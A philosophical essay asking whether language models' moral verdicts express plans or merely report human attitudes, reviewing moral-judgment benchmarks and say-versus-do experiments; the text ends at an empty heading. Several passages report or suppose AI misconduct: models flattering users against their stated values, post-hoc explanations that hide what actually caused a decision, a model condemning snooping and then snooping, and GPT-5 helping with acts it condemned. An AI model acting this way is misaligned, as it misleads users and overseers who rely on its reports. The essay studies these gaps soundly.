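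Even an engine that stuck to its attack would not obviously be making judgments. Gibbard thinks we can't interpret most organisms, in any full-bodied sense, as asking what to do and accepting or rejecting answers. People, like dogs chasing squirrels, often act from habit or emotion, but they can also discuss what to do and let their conclusions govern how they feel and act. A language model can at least produce the words for such a discussion. Gibbard's and Bratman's accounts and the other theories of moral judgment suggest six conditions that a model's verdicts might have to meet to express a plan.

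### One state behind the verdict and the conduct

A company's website might say that it never reads customers' mail, when the only reason it doesn't is that its engineers haven't found time to build the software. The company's words would then match its conduct by coincidence. The same could be true of a model if training had taught it separately to condemn snooping and to decline certain requests to use tools.

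On Gibbard's theory, the state expressed by calling an act wrong must itself be able to guide conduct, so the plan reading requires a model's verdicts and conduct to have a common source. Hare and other internalists also require a close connection between moral judgment and motivation, but Brink, an externalist, does not.

Agreement between verdicts and conduct is therefore weak evidence. Researchers would learn more by changing whatever produces the verdict and checking whether the conduct changes too. Even if it does, the common source of the verdict and the conduct might not be a plan. For example, a model that could no longer recognize a file as a letter might stop condemning opening it and stop refusing to open it, but only because it had lost a fact about the file. The change should affect what the model favors doing with the letter without affecting its grasp of the facts. If the verdict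 changed and the conduct regularly stayed the same, that would count against a common source. A single lapse wouldn't, since Milgram's volunteers also acted against a norm they accepted.

### Hypothetical cases and other people's positions

For Gibbard, to judge that a nurse shouldn't read a patient's diary is to plan for the case of being that nurse, so a model whose plans covered only its own next action couldn't make that judgment. Its plans needn't cover everything, though. Bratman stresses that people make partial plans and fill them in over time. Ayars wouldn't require plans for other people's positions, because she takes a judgment about the nurse to be a decision made on the nurse's behalf.

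Researchers could ask a model what the nurse should do, and then give it her job in a simulated hospital, with the diary in a folder it can open. If the model answers that she shouldn't read the diary but then reads it itself, this counts against its having a plan for her case. The result isn't conclusive, because the model may think that different rules apply to software. But then it should also give those rules when asked directly what an AI system may open. If it mentions them only to excuse having read the diary, they probably weren't part of the plan.

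A model never faces a case as remote as being Brutus, so there is no conduct to observe. The best available evidence that its verdict on such a case expresses a plan would be its consistency with the model's verdicts on cases it does face.

### Ruling out incompatible verdicts

Bratman can want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both. But it would be irrational for him to intend both. On his view, a person's intentions should fit together into a plan that she could carry out if her beliefs are true. Gibbard relies on a similar demand to explain why people who give opposite verdicts disagree. So if a model plans not to open private mail, and a user asks it to find out whether her sister is lying, it shouldn't treat opening the sister's mail as a way to find out.

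Consistency alone shows little, since even a thermostat is consistent. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes planning as a form of thinking guided by norms such as consistency, so it matters how a model responds when it finds a conflict. Lazar similarly thinks that an apparent contradiction gives agents grounds to resolve it, though he doesn't expect them to stick rigidly to their past judgments. A model would fail the condition if it called an act wrong, then called the same act fine, and didn't try to reconcile the two verdicts when a user pointed this out.

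Cognitivists also require consistency, because beliefs shouldn't contradict each other, so this condition can't decide between the two theories. It is more useful against the report reading. Reports about different groups don't conflict, so a model that only reported attitudes could call an act wrong in one answer and fine in another if the answers described different groups.

The demand may have exceptions. Actualists think that Claire, in Shea's example, should visit her uncle and should also stay home and call him. We may not want to deny that actualists make moral judgments, so a model that made both judgments wouldn't clearly fail either.

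### Changing its mind

Suppose a user persuades a model that a parent may read a young child's messages if the child is in danger. She thinks her son is in danger and connects the model to his account. If the argument changed the model's plan, the model should now read his messages if she asks, but it should still decline to read her husband's.

Smith's argument leads us to expect this sort of carry-over from verdicts to conduct in good and strong-willed people. Gibbard thinks discussion does much to shape the states that moral words express, and Lu makes reflection one of his three conditions. A model could have a plan without being open to argument, since a fanatic keeps to a plan against every argument. Openness to argument is instead evidence that the model accepts a norm and isn't merely in its grip. But if a model's verdicts change and its conduct never follows, the verdicts aren't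 expressing the state that guides its conduct.

A model that gave way to everybody would also be a poor candidate for having plans. Bratman describes somebody who has decided to go to the theater and then finds that the tickets cost more than he expected, or hears about a concert he could attend instead. He may reasonably go to the play even if he would have changed his mind on reflection, because reconsidering takes time and can upset his other plans. Bratman thinks that people mostly decide whether to reconsider out of habit, and that such habits are reasonable if they serve a person's rational desires well enough in the long run. If many users try to talk a model out of its scruples, a habit of rarely reconsidering them might serve it well.

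To find out whether an argument's reasoning changes a model's answer, researchers should compare the effects of a good argument, a bad argument of the same length, and a repeated request. If all three work equally well, the model is responding to pressure.

### Disagreeing with most people

In a split case, the model's own verdict differs from its estimate of what most people would say. A model could have a plan without having any split cases, because no theory implies that a planner must disagree with the majority. A conformist has plans, and so does somebody whose opinions happen to be ordinary. If the model does have split cases, the plan reading implies that its conduct in those cases will tend to follow its verdict. It would count against this reading if the model's conduct regularly followed its estimate of public opinion instead.

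Deciding whose opinions to compare with a model's verdicts is difficult. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* notes that the reward models used in training track the combined preferences of crowd workers, not the attitudes of the current user. A model that departs from public opinion might therefore be reporting the opinions of the crowd workers or its developer. Researchers should ask the model to estimate the opinions of several groups, then set a task in which acting on its own verdict would differ from acting on any of those estimates.

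Brophy's *Black Box Deployed* (2025) imagines a system trained on texts from before the American Civil War. Such a system might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape slavery, but Brophy hopes a sophisticated one would endorse the escape despite its training. That endorsement would be good evidence against the report reading. The same endorsement from a present-day model would be much weaker evidence, because almost everyone whose opinion it might be reporting agrees that Huck did right.

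Huck thinks he is doing wrong by helping Jim, but he helps him anyway. A model like him would repeat its society's verdict but act better than if it followed that verdict. Its conduct would be independent of majority opinion, but this wouldn't support reading its verdict as a plan, because something other than the verdict would be guiding its conduct.

### Keeping the plan when the role or the wording changes

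A plan is for a situation, so it shouldn't depend on how somebody describes it. If a model declines to open "my wife's private messages" but opens "the inbox for account 2", even though it has been told that the account is the wife's, it seems to be reacting to the wording. Lazar uses "robustness" for giving the same output when the input changes only in morally irrelevant ways. Bratman's account also requires some stability. So does interpretationism, since there would be no settled attitude to ascribe if a verdict flipped with every paraphrase. But people are swayed by wording too, so we can't require perfect stability.

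Lazar also asks whether, when a model's answers vary from one sample to the next but converge over many samples, the convergent answer is the model's true one. Sampling many times may be a good way to measure a tendency. But a user who hands a mailbox over to a model usually gets a single run, and a plan that appeared only in the average of a hundred runs might not guide that run.

When a model changes role, whether a plan survives depends on whose plan we mean. If a business names the assistant "Aria" and gives it a more cheerful manner, the Assistant's plan should survive. If a user has the model write a burglar's lines in a story, the lines don't count against the Assistant's plan. But if the model is given real tools and uses them to commit burglary in character, the system as a whole has no stable plan against burglary, even if the Assistant does. Some changes of role also matter morally.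 For example, a model may be right to open a mailbox for the mailbox's owner but refuse to open it for anyone else.

### Three things called a model's values

People who talk about a model's values may mean sentences in its developer's document, the model's descriptions of itself, or how it is disposed to act. A model may tell a user that her dull poem is brilliant even if the document and the model's descriptions of itself both state that it doesn't flatter users.

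A document that prescribes how a model should behave is not itself the model's plan. It can influence the model through training, but it explains the model's conduct only if a different document would have led to different conduct. Lazar argues that any set of prescriptions for AI agents will be incomplete, because nobody can write down rules for all the situations the agents will face. The model therefore has to fill in the details, much as Bratman has to work out how to get to the airport. How it does this is better evidence of its plans than how accurately it can recite the document.

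The model's statements about itself also have to depend on its dispositions. Suppose a developer trains a model on the document and then accidentally rewards flattery. If the model still says it doesn't flatter people, it may just be repeating the document. If it starts to admit that it flatters them, its statement at least tracks its conduct. But a smoker can accurately say that he smokes without having a plan to smoke. For "I don't flatter people" to express a plan, the model would have to treat flattery as a lapse, for instance by giving the poet a more honest opinion once it noticed what it had done.

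### Plans that training put there

Instilling a plan in a model through training doesn't by itself make the plan the developer's. People don't invent their values from nothing either. Gibbard describes us as shaped by natural selection as a species and by complex social dynamics as individuals. If a girl's parents taught her not to read other people's letters, and she now leaves them alone because she thinks reading them is wrong, the plan is hers.

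The comparison between raising a child and training a model leaves out several differences. A child wants things before anyone teaches her morals, and she has to reconcile what she learns with those wants. She argues with her parents, resents her brother for reading her diary, and eventually leaves home. A developer can specify a model's values in much more detail than a parent can, test the model on thousands of cases, and retrain it if its verdicts aren't what the developer intended.

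Lazar mentions another difference. He explains that people manage, despite rarely being coherent, because institutions hold them to account and other people informally enforce norms. If a woman condemns snooping and then snoops, her friends may remember what she said. A model that begins each conversation without memory is usually talking to someone who doesn't know what it said before.

Most of these differences matter more to whether a model is autonomous or responsible than to whether it has a plan. Recruits who learn a fire drill by rote still have a plan for a fire. But the child's resentment does matter to whether she can judge an act morally wrong in Gibbard's sense. A model also has no friends who remember, so its verdicts and conduct are less likely to be brought into line with each other after training.

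### Predicting a good person and doing the same

Suppose a model responds to every request by predicting what a good person would do in its place and then doing it. If a user asks it to search her partner's inbox, it predicts that a good person would decline, so it declines.

The model's prediction of what a good person would do is a belief about that person's behavior, which seems to favor the report reading. A con man could make the same prediction in order to exploit the good person. Unlike him, the model has something in it that favors doing what the good person would do, and on Gibbard's view that could be a plan.

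The content of the plan depends on how the model identifies good people. If it counts people as good when its human raters approve of them, it has a conformist's plan to do whatever the raters approve of. If it learned that the raters had come to approve of snooping, it would snoop. If it could instead conclude that the raters were wrong about who is good, it would be deciding for itself what to do, and imagining a good person would just be its way of deciding.

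A language model may produce the Assistant's next action simply by predicting it, and the software then carries it out. It is harder to say whether there is a plan in this case, because the model doesn't separately decide to follow the prediction. We might look at what the model does when the Assistant's conduct departs from what it said. Suppose the Assistant says it will leave the mailbox shut, and the model is then given a log showing that the Assistant opened it. Someone who was only forecasting the Assistant's behavior would conclude that the Assistant snoops and expect more of the same, while someone with a plan not to snoop would close the mailbox, tell the user, and try not to do it again.

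If a model's predictions about what a good character would do determine how it acts, rule out alternatives and lead it to correct its lapses, they already function as a plan. A skeptic could answer that the model makes amends only because it predicts that a good character would, but Gibbard's theory gives us little reason to ask for anything more. Keshet would still deny that the plan was the model's own.

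Brophy considers the objection that simulated ethics is "moral fakery". He accepts comparing the system to an actor who portrays virtue without possessing it, as long as the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. That reliability may be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy the system. But a human actor has other purposes, and he may stop behaving virtuously when it would harm his interests. If the system had no other purposes that could make it stop, it would be hard to say what its simulated virtue lacked, compared with real virtue, as a guide to conduct.

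Imitation also works only where there is somebody to imitate. A model that talks to ten thousand people at once is in a position no good person has ever been in, so it has little basis for predicting what a good person would do there.

### Competence and having a plan

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence (understanding reasons) from practical competence (acting on them), which helps explain what most tests of moral reasoning leave open. The con man may have plenty of analytical competence. Lazar points out that a person can also be terrible at understanding reasons and still be intuitively disposed to do the right thing. He thinks that turning analytical competence into practical competence requires an agent's representations to cohere with its dispositions to act, which is close to requiring that its verdicts and its conduct have a common source.

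But practical competence means responding well to reasons, and a plan can be bad. A model that was committed to helping every user snoop and said snooping was right could meet all six conditions and still lack practical competence.

Brophy asks whether a system is fit to use where its actions matter morally, as with a self-driving public bus. He assumes that such systems have no moral agency and judges them by their observable behavior. His ten criteria overlap only partly with the conditions for having a plan.

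| Brophy's criterion | What the system has to do | How it bears on having a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Act within the range of ethically defensible human responses | A good mimic could meet it, and a committed villain would fail it |
| Context sensitivity | Notice relevant social and cultural details and adjust to them | Helps the system recognize which situation it is in |
| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values across situations | Close to ruling out incompatible verdicts |
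| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable disagreement and its own uncertainty | Not necessary, since dogmatic people have plans |
| Systemic resilience | Keep up its ethical performance under attack or stress | Close to keeping a plan when the role or wording changes |
| Trustworthiness | Justify people's reliance through its record on other criteria | Not necessary, since a plan can be a bad one |
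| Corrigibility | Change in response to human feedback or retraining | Overlaps with revision by argument, but includes change without persuasion |
| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into its decisions | Doesn't establish that the stated reasons guide its conduct |
| Functional autonomy | Carry out morally significant tasks without constant oversight | Provides conduct for a plan to guide |
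| Moral imagination | Respond well to new dilemmas and, ideally, criticize flawed norms | Likely to produce split cases |

Brophy's purpose differs most from the search for plans on partial transparency. He accepts "sound confabulation", his term for a well-reasoned justification that a system gives after a decision, whether or not it reflects what caused the decision. He argues that people do something similar. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Gibbard also discusses, holds that people's moral reasoning mostly constructs justifications for intuitive judgments already made. A confabulated justification can still help a user think about whether the decision was a good one. But if a model explains that it left a mailbox shut out of respect for privacy, and the real cause was the word "password" in the request, the explanation will mislead anyone who relies on it to predict what the model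 will do with a mailbox that has no password.

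## Tests of the verdicts themselves

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) note in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluations of models' moral competence have mostly checked whether models can match human judgments. A good anthropologist could match those judgments without sharing anyone's morals, so disagreements between models and people are more informative than agreements, if we can work out what causes them.

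### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, may be the best candidate for the report reading. A user typed in an act, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Its builders trained it to reproduce crowd workers' judgments, so an answer the crowd wouldn't have given counted as an error. It also had no tools and could only answer.

People disagreed about whether Delphi described morality or prescribed it. Its builders presented it as a descriptive model of people's moral judgments. Zeerak Talat and other critics objected that a machine that replies "it's wrong" to a stranger's question is in effect telling her what to do, and that it gives the annotators' opinions an authority they haven't earned. Fraser and colleagues, cited in Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), found that Delphi's principles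 resembled liberal Western ones, with autonomy ahead of community and divinity. The builders replied that they weren't proposing to make an AI a moral authority, and that Delphi was a research prototype whose answers people shouldn't take as advice.

Delphi's builders and critics could both be right. A dictionary describes how people use words, but people consult it to find out how they should use them. The builders' reply was about how to use Delphi, and the critics worried about its effects, so neither point conflicts with the view that its verdicts were reports.

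In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) say that Delphi modeled common moral intuitions well but lacked deeper competence. They compare predicting moral judgments with predicting people's answers to math questions. A perfect predictor would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. If most people answered that 6 divided by ½ is 3, its output would be 3, whereas someone who could do arithmetic would answer 12, even if she knew that most people would get it wrong.

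### Everyday quarrels

Later models aren't trained only to agree with a crowd, and their verdicts do differ from popular ones. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Readers vote on the comments, and the verdict in the top-scoring comment becomes the official one. Each model had to choose one of the forum's five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or more information is needed. As far as the researchers could tell, the posts were too recent to have been in the models' training data.

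In one post, an eighteen-year-old with social anxiety had asked her sister to go into a store and buy her emergency contraception. The sister told her to buy it herself. The top Reddit commenter blamed the sister, reasoning that a possible pregnancy was the wrong time for a lesson in confidence. GPT-4's verdict was that nobody was to blame, Claude Haiku's was that the sister was not to blame, and Gemma 7B's was that both were. Most of the models' responses discussed whether to support or challenge an anxious person, and did not treat her need for emergency contraception as important.

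Redditors cleared the poster and blamed the other party in 76.4% of cases, so a model that always gave that verdict would match them about three times in four. To correct for this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4 came closest to the Redditors, at only 0.34. But when the researchers ran the same posts again, GPT-4's verdicts matched its earlier ones at 0.85 and Claude Haiku's at 0.89, so these models' disagreement with Redditors was mostly stable.

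A stable disagreement need not reflect a moral stance. Llama 2 7B blamed only the poster in 79.2% of cases and only the other party in about 1%, which looks more like trouble with the labels than a moral outlook. A model might also be estimating Redditors' opinions badly, or reporting the opinions of some other group. And because the instructions used the forum's own definitions, a model could have been answering within the forum's practice without endorsing it, which would fit the detached reading.

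Together, the seven models tracked popular opinion to some extent. The more of them cleared a poster, the larger the share of commenters who had also cleared that poster. Two explanations fit this equally well. Each model may report popular opinion unreliably, with errors that partly cancel out across models, or the models and commenters may share some morals but apply them differently.

### Values in the abstract and in particular cases

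Psychologists who follow Jonathan Haidt sort moral concerns into "foundations", such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. One of their questionnaires asks how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and another asks how wrong particular violations are. In 2024, José Luiz Nunes and co-authors gave both to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model was reasonably consistent within a questionnaire, but the values it endorsed in the abstract barely predicted its verdicts on particular violations, a mismatch the researchers called hypocrisy.

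"Hypocrisy" may be too strong a word, since a hypocrite's words conflict with his conduct, and here the conflict was between two sets of answers. But the result counts against reading the abstract answers as statements of a plan. If a woman says that loyalty matters a great deal and then sees nothing wrong in any particular betrayal, we doubt that her first answer told us much about her. The result is easier to explain if the verdicts report human attitudes. A model could have learned separately how people fill in questionnaires about their values and how they react to cases, without connecting the two.

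*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) uses only the questionnaire about particular violations, so it doesn't test that inconsistency again. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate 116 violations from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and compared their ratings with those of a sample of Americans in a survey published in 2015. The violations included a student copying a classmate's answers on a makeup exam and an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company had done the year before.

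On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty. The survey also included breaches of mere convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. All the models except the Grok and Meta models gave these an average rating of about 0. These models can therefore distinguish conventions from moral rules, at least in their survey ratings. Semler suggested that a system might need this ability to have moral concepts.

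Kirgis found that, for almost every developer, the verdicts of larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. If the verdicts were reports of what Americans think, we would expect more capable models to give more accurate ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of the report reading, on which "it's wrong" means "most people would call it wrong".

The result doesn't rule out that the verdicts report somebody else's opinions. The ratings clustered by developer, and the more capable models may have learned more accurately what their developer's raters approve of. Kirgis can't say at which stage of training the differences arose. He also warns that he had few questions and only one human sample, which was already ten years old.

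### Changing the details of a case

A plan should respond to facts that matter and ignore those that don't. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which the model must either keep or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers then changed the description by either spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the chooser, so that "hostages" became "your family".

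The researchers asked each model about each version of a dilemma 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options, and recorded how often it broke the rule. In the original versions, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all of them broke it more often after each kind of change, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. If a model originally chose to kill the gang's leader in 12 of its 60 answers, a 10-point increase would raise that to 18, and it would still refuse in most of its answers.

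Models that were initially stricter shifted about as much as the others. So a low rate of rule-breaking in one version of a case doesn't show that the model will break the rule as rarely when someone describes the case differently.

Some of this sensitivity is compatible with having a plan. Many people think they may do more for their own family than for strangers, and a plan can include that distinction. Changing a verdict because a description mentions "terrified screams" is harder to defend, since anyone who reads about kidnapped hostages can assume they are terrified. But vivid suffering also swayed the 132 people who took Sauter and Schirmer's survey, by about 10 points, so being swayed this way can't disqualify a model from making moral judgments.

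The comparison with people matters more for the view that verdicts report human attitudes, because accurate reports should shift when people's judgments do. People's judgments shifted most when the victims were close to them and least when the description spelled out the benefits, whereas most models' verdicts shifted most when it spelled out the benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original cases didn't necessarily shift with them either. This suggests that the models' verdicts either reported human attitudes poorly or didn't report them at all. However, the survey covered only 20 dilemmas. If the participants were spread evenly over the four versions of each, only about 33 people judged any one version, so part of the mismatch may be noise.

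Emotions that have little to do with an act can also affect the verdict. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added phrases such as "feeling joy" or "out of anger" to first-person descriptions of acts and asked seven models to rate how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7. On 4,678 situations that people tend to disagree about, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's average ratings moved by less than a quarter of a point in either direction.

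Saim and Jiang also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by a few words. For example, a woman may reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it's their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. They added the same emotion to all four claims in a group and checked whether the two unreasonable claims then got a higher average rating than the two reasonable ones. The highest rate was 20% of groups, for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with negative emotions. The rate was 3% or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, so large models seem much less prone to this error.

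Remorse was an exception to the general pattern, because on average it made acts more acceptable to the models. In one description, someone feels remorse while buying a purebred puppy instead of adopting one from a shelter. On Gibbard's account, wrongness depends partly on whether other people's resentment is warranted, and remorse might make such resentment less warranted. But the buyer's remorse has no bearing on whether to buy the puppy. The models may have been rating the speaker instead of the act.

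Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts that models do. But they based this on four annotators, one of whom did show the pattern, so we shouldn't put much weight on their conclusion.

### Disputes about the quality of models' reasoning

A verdict may be right by luck, so some researchers examine the reasoning behind it. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, benchmarks reach different conclusions about moral competence because they define it differently.

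Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of lay people to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion and list any further information they would want. Almost 600 assessors then compared pairs of answers. On 12 cases from the literature, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of these tasks, and several did better. The researchers also prepared 12 new cases, with the morally loaded words removed and the relevant details buried among irrelevant ones. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay people at identifying the morally relevant features.

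The differences were modest, although the researchers call this a striking reversal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for identifying relevant features, at −0.35 on a log-odds scale, which means that assessors would prefer its answer to the lay person's about 41% of the time. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each case but used each model's first answer. And assessors rated the professional philosophers no higher than the lay people, so it isn't clear what they were rewarding. Still, the basic worry is reasonable, because a user's account of a family quarrel includes irrelevant details that a published dilemma leaves out.

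*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests models' moral reasoning against written criteria rather than assessors' preferences. For 1,000 scenarios, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning. Each criterion had a weight, which was negative if it described something a good answer should avoid. A language model judged which criteria each model's reasoning met. On average, the reasoning of 14 models met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Models' scores on popular math and coding tests didn't predict their scores on *MoReBench*.

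Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They point out that an answer to an open-ended question needn't mention every relevant consideration, so they asked models to write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what was in the philosophers' lists. The same models' open-ended answers scored only 68.2 to 71.9 out of 100 against the philosophers' lists.

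Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria broke the benchmark's own rules, because they were too specific or demanded several things at once. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark and propose rewrites for those that weren't general enough, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer. This changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

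Zhu and Lazar are right that the original scores understated what models can do. MoReBench's creators had asked experts to write high-quality answers to 30 of the cases, and these averaged only about 0.54 out of 1. But Zhu and Lazar's results may overstate the models' ability. Mistral 7B, a small and old model, covered 85.7% of the human criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. After the rewrite, the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either these models hardly differ in moral reasoning or, as seems more likely, the revised test has become too easy to detect the difference.

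The outcome of this dispute matters little to the choice between plans and reports, because someone who knew what philosophers tend to write could produce an excellent list of considerations without being moved by any of them. MoReBench includes 150 cases in which models had to reason within a given moral theory, and they did fairly well, with average scores of 65.9% for Kant's ethics and 64.8% for Bentham's utilitarianism. These scores don't show that the models accepted both theories, since a model can reason within a theory without accepting it, just as the Catholic can advise his Orthodox friend without sharing his faith.

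One of the benchmark's lower scores was for helping to resolve the dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning satisfied only 32.3% of the criteria. Chiu and colleagues found that the Claude models often surveyed the considerations and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without any concrete steps. Such reasoning leaves open what to do, whereas a planning state would settle it. This is only weak evidence that the models' verdicts don't express plans, because the scores are for the reasoning a model produces before its answer, and the answer may be more definite.

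### Imitation and adversarial tests

Models are trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, including many of the standard test cases and discussions of them. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) say in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which they call the facsimile problem. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university publication, they rely on a distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate.

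Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests using cases that models are unlikely to have seen, and that a model is likely to get wrong if it judges by resemblance to familiar cases. In one example, artificial insemination within a family makes a father also a half-brother. Such a model might condemn this as incest, although nobody involved has sex with a relative.

Haas and colleagues also want researchers to vary many details of the same case. If a man lies to his wife, a model's verdict should depend on whether he is planning her surprise party, but not on the day of the week. Researchers need to vary the form of the question too, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. Moral norms differ between cultures, so a single answer key won't work for a model that people use all over the world. Haas and colleagues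 don't expect a clever test to solve this problem.

Joshua May, one of the co-authors, doesn't think current systems have moral competence but allows that future ones might. Others would set a stricter standard. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, mentions a strong sense of "moral competence" that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

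Adversarial tests are the best way to find out whether a model is only matching words. If it is, its verdicts express neither a plan nor a belief about what people think. But a model could pass every such test and still only be reporting human attitudes. After ten years, the anthropologist can work out what the tribe would say about a case that has never come up, such as whether the ban on a dead man's name covers his old email address. She has to understand the reasons behind the ban to do that, but she still doesn't accept it.

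### What human raters can tell

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed people pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4. When the raters didn't know an AI was involved, they generally thought GPT-4's were better. When the researchers asked them which evaluation came from a computer, they identified it more often than chance would predict. GPT-4 therefore failed to pass for a person, possibly because its answers seemed too good. Its advantage in the ratings was greater for moral transgressions than for breaches of convention. The researchers suggest this may be because it gave more impartial and nuanced justifications.

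In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that a model's answers could rival those of an expert ethicist, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist, in perceived moral expertise. Together, these studies show that people find models' moral writing convincing. As May told UAB Reporter, though, calling this moral expertise assumes an ability that nobody can yet test for.

The raters saw only the text, so they could have detected a plan only if it left traces in the writing. The qualities they liked may even be evidence against a plan, because people who have to live with a decision are often partial and impatient with nuance, and someone with nothing at stake can more easily survey both sides impartially.

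### Comparing a verdict with an estimate of public opinion

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared models' verdicts with people's. They didn't ask the models what Redditors would say, so we can't tell whether a model that disagreed with the forum could have predicted the forum's verdict. It would be better to ask the same model both whether each act is wrong and what most people would say about it. The table shows what the answers could reveal when the model's own verdict is that the act is wrong.

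| Model's estimate of the majority | Actual majority | What the combination suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | "Wrong" | Fits a plan and a report equally well |
| "Wrong" | "Fine" | Fits a plan, or a report based on a mistaken estimate |
| "Fine" | "Fine" | The model knowingly departs from the majority |
| "Fine" | "Wrong" | The model departs from what it takes the majority to think |

Only the last two rows are split cases, in which the model can't simply be reporting its estimate of majority opinion. In the second row, the model disagrees with the public, but this isn't a split case. A study that collects only verdicts can't distinguish the second row from the third.

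Random variation can also look like a split. Suppose a model answers "wrong" 90% of the time to both questions, independently. If researchers ask each question once, the two answers will differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, even though the model's tendencies are identical. To avoid this, researchers should repeat both questions many times and count a case as split only if the two sets of answers clearly differ. They should also ask the questions in separate conversations so that the first answer doesn't influence the second.

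Even a model with a firm stance might produce few split cases, because it might overestimate how many people agree with it, as people tend to do. A low number of splits is therefore poor evidence for the report reading. But a substantial number that persisted when the test was repeated would be good evidence against the version of that reading in which the model reports its estimate of what most people think.

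Such a result would not rule out other versions of the view that the model reports human attitudes. The model might be reporting the opinions of its raters or its developer. A detached verdict can also differ from majority opinion. For example, a meat-eater who tells his vegetarian friend not to eat a dish knows that most people would eat it.

Suppose one ideal model plans never to read other people's private messages, and another reports, without error, what people with that plan would say. The two models will give the same verdicts and reasons in every case, and do equally well on new and misleading cases. They will also agree in every split case, because the people whose views the second model reports know that others disagree with them.

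A question about changing attitudes does not distinguish the planner from an accurate reporter, because both will say that reading private messages would still be wrong if everybody came to approve of it. The planner's plan covers that situation too. Although there would then be no disapproval left to report, the reporter will give the same answer because most people who think snooping is wrong think it would still be wrong if everyone approved of it.

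## Experiments that compare what models say with what they do

An ideal planner, whose moral verdicts express its plans, and an ideal reporter, whose verdicts report human attitudes, give the same answer to every question. But they may act differently, for example when a user gives them access to someone else's mailbox. Comparing what a model says with what it does is therefore the most direct test of whether its verdicts express plans.

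In a good comparison, researchers ask the model for a verdict on the same act that it then has a chance to perform, and they have the model act instead of asking what it would do. Many published studies meet only one of these conditions.

### Harmless acts that people condemn

Most people think it is wrong for a family to cook and eat their dog after a car has killed it, though they struggle to say whom it harms. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports two studies that presented language models with harmless but taboo acts like this one.

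In the first study, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 gave verdicts similar to people's, but they condemned the acts slightly less and were slightly less inclined to prevent them. The models' ratings of how wrong an act was depended on their ratings of how bothersome it was, not how harmful, and people's judgments follow the same pattern. A model could show this pattern because it had learned that people condemn what bothers them and was reporting their attitudes, or because it had acquired its plans from people, so this study doesn't favor either reading.

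The second study put GPT-5 in an agentic mode, where users asked it directly to help with the acts. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but frequently helped with them. In a control scenario where the user was openly malicious, it always refused. We would expect this if "it's wrong" reported that people disapprove, and something else, such as training against helping malicious people, determined what GPT-5 did.

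But GPT-5's verdict was about the owner's act, not its own. On Gibbard's view, to judge that the owner shouldn't eat his dog is to plan not to eat it if one were the owner, and GPT-5 only helped him. A librarian may be appalled by what a man wants to cook and still find him the cookbook, because she thinks what he eats is his own business. GPT-5 may have a similar view, especially since the models in the first study were less inclined than people to prevent the acts. To find out, researchers could ask GPT-5 whether it would be wrong *for it* to help. If it said yes and then helped, that would be much better evidence against the plan reading.

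### Stated values and hypothetical choices

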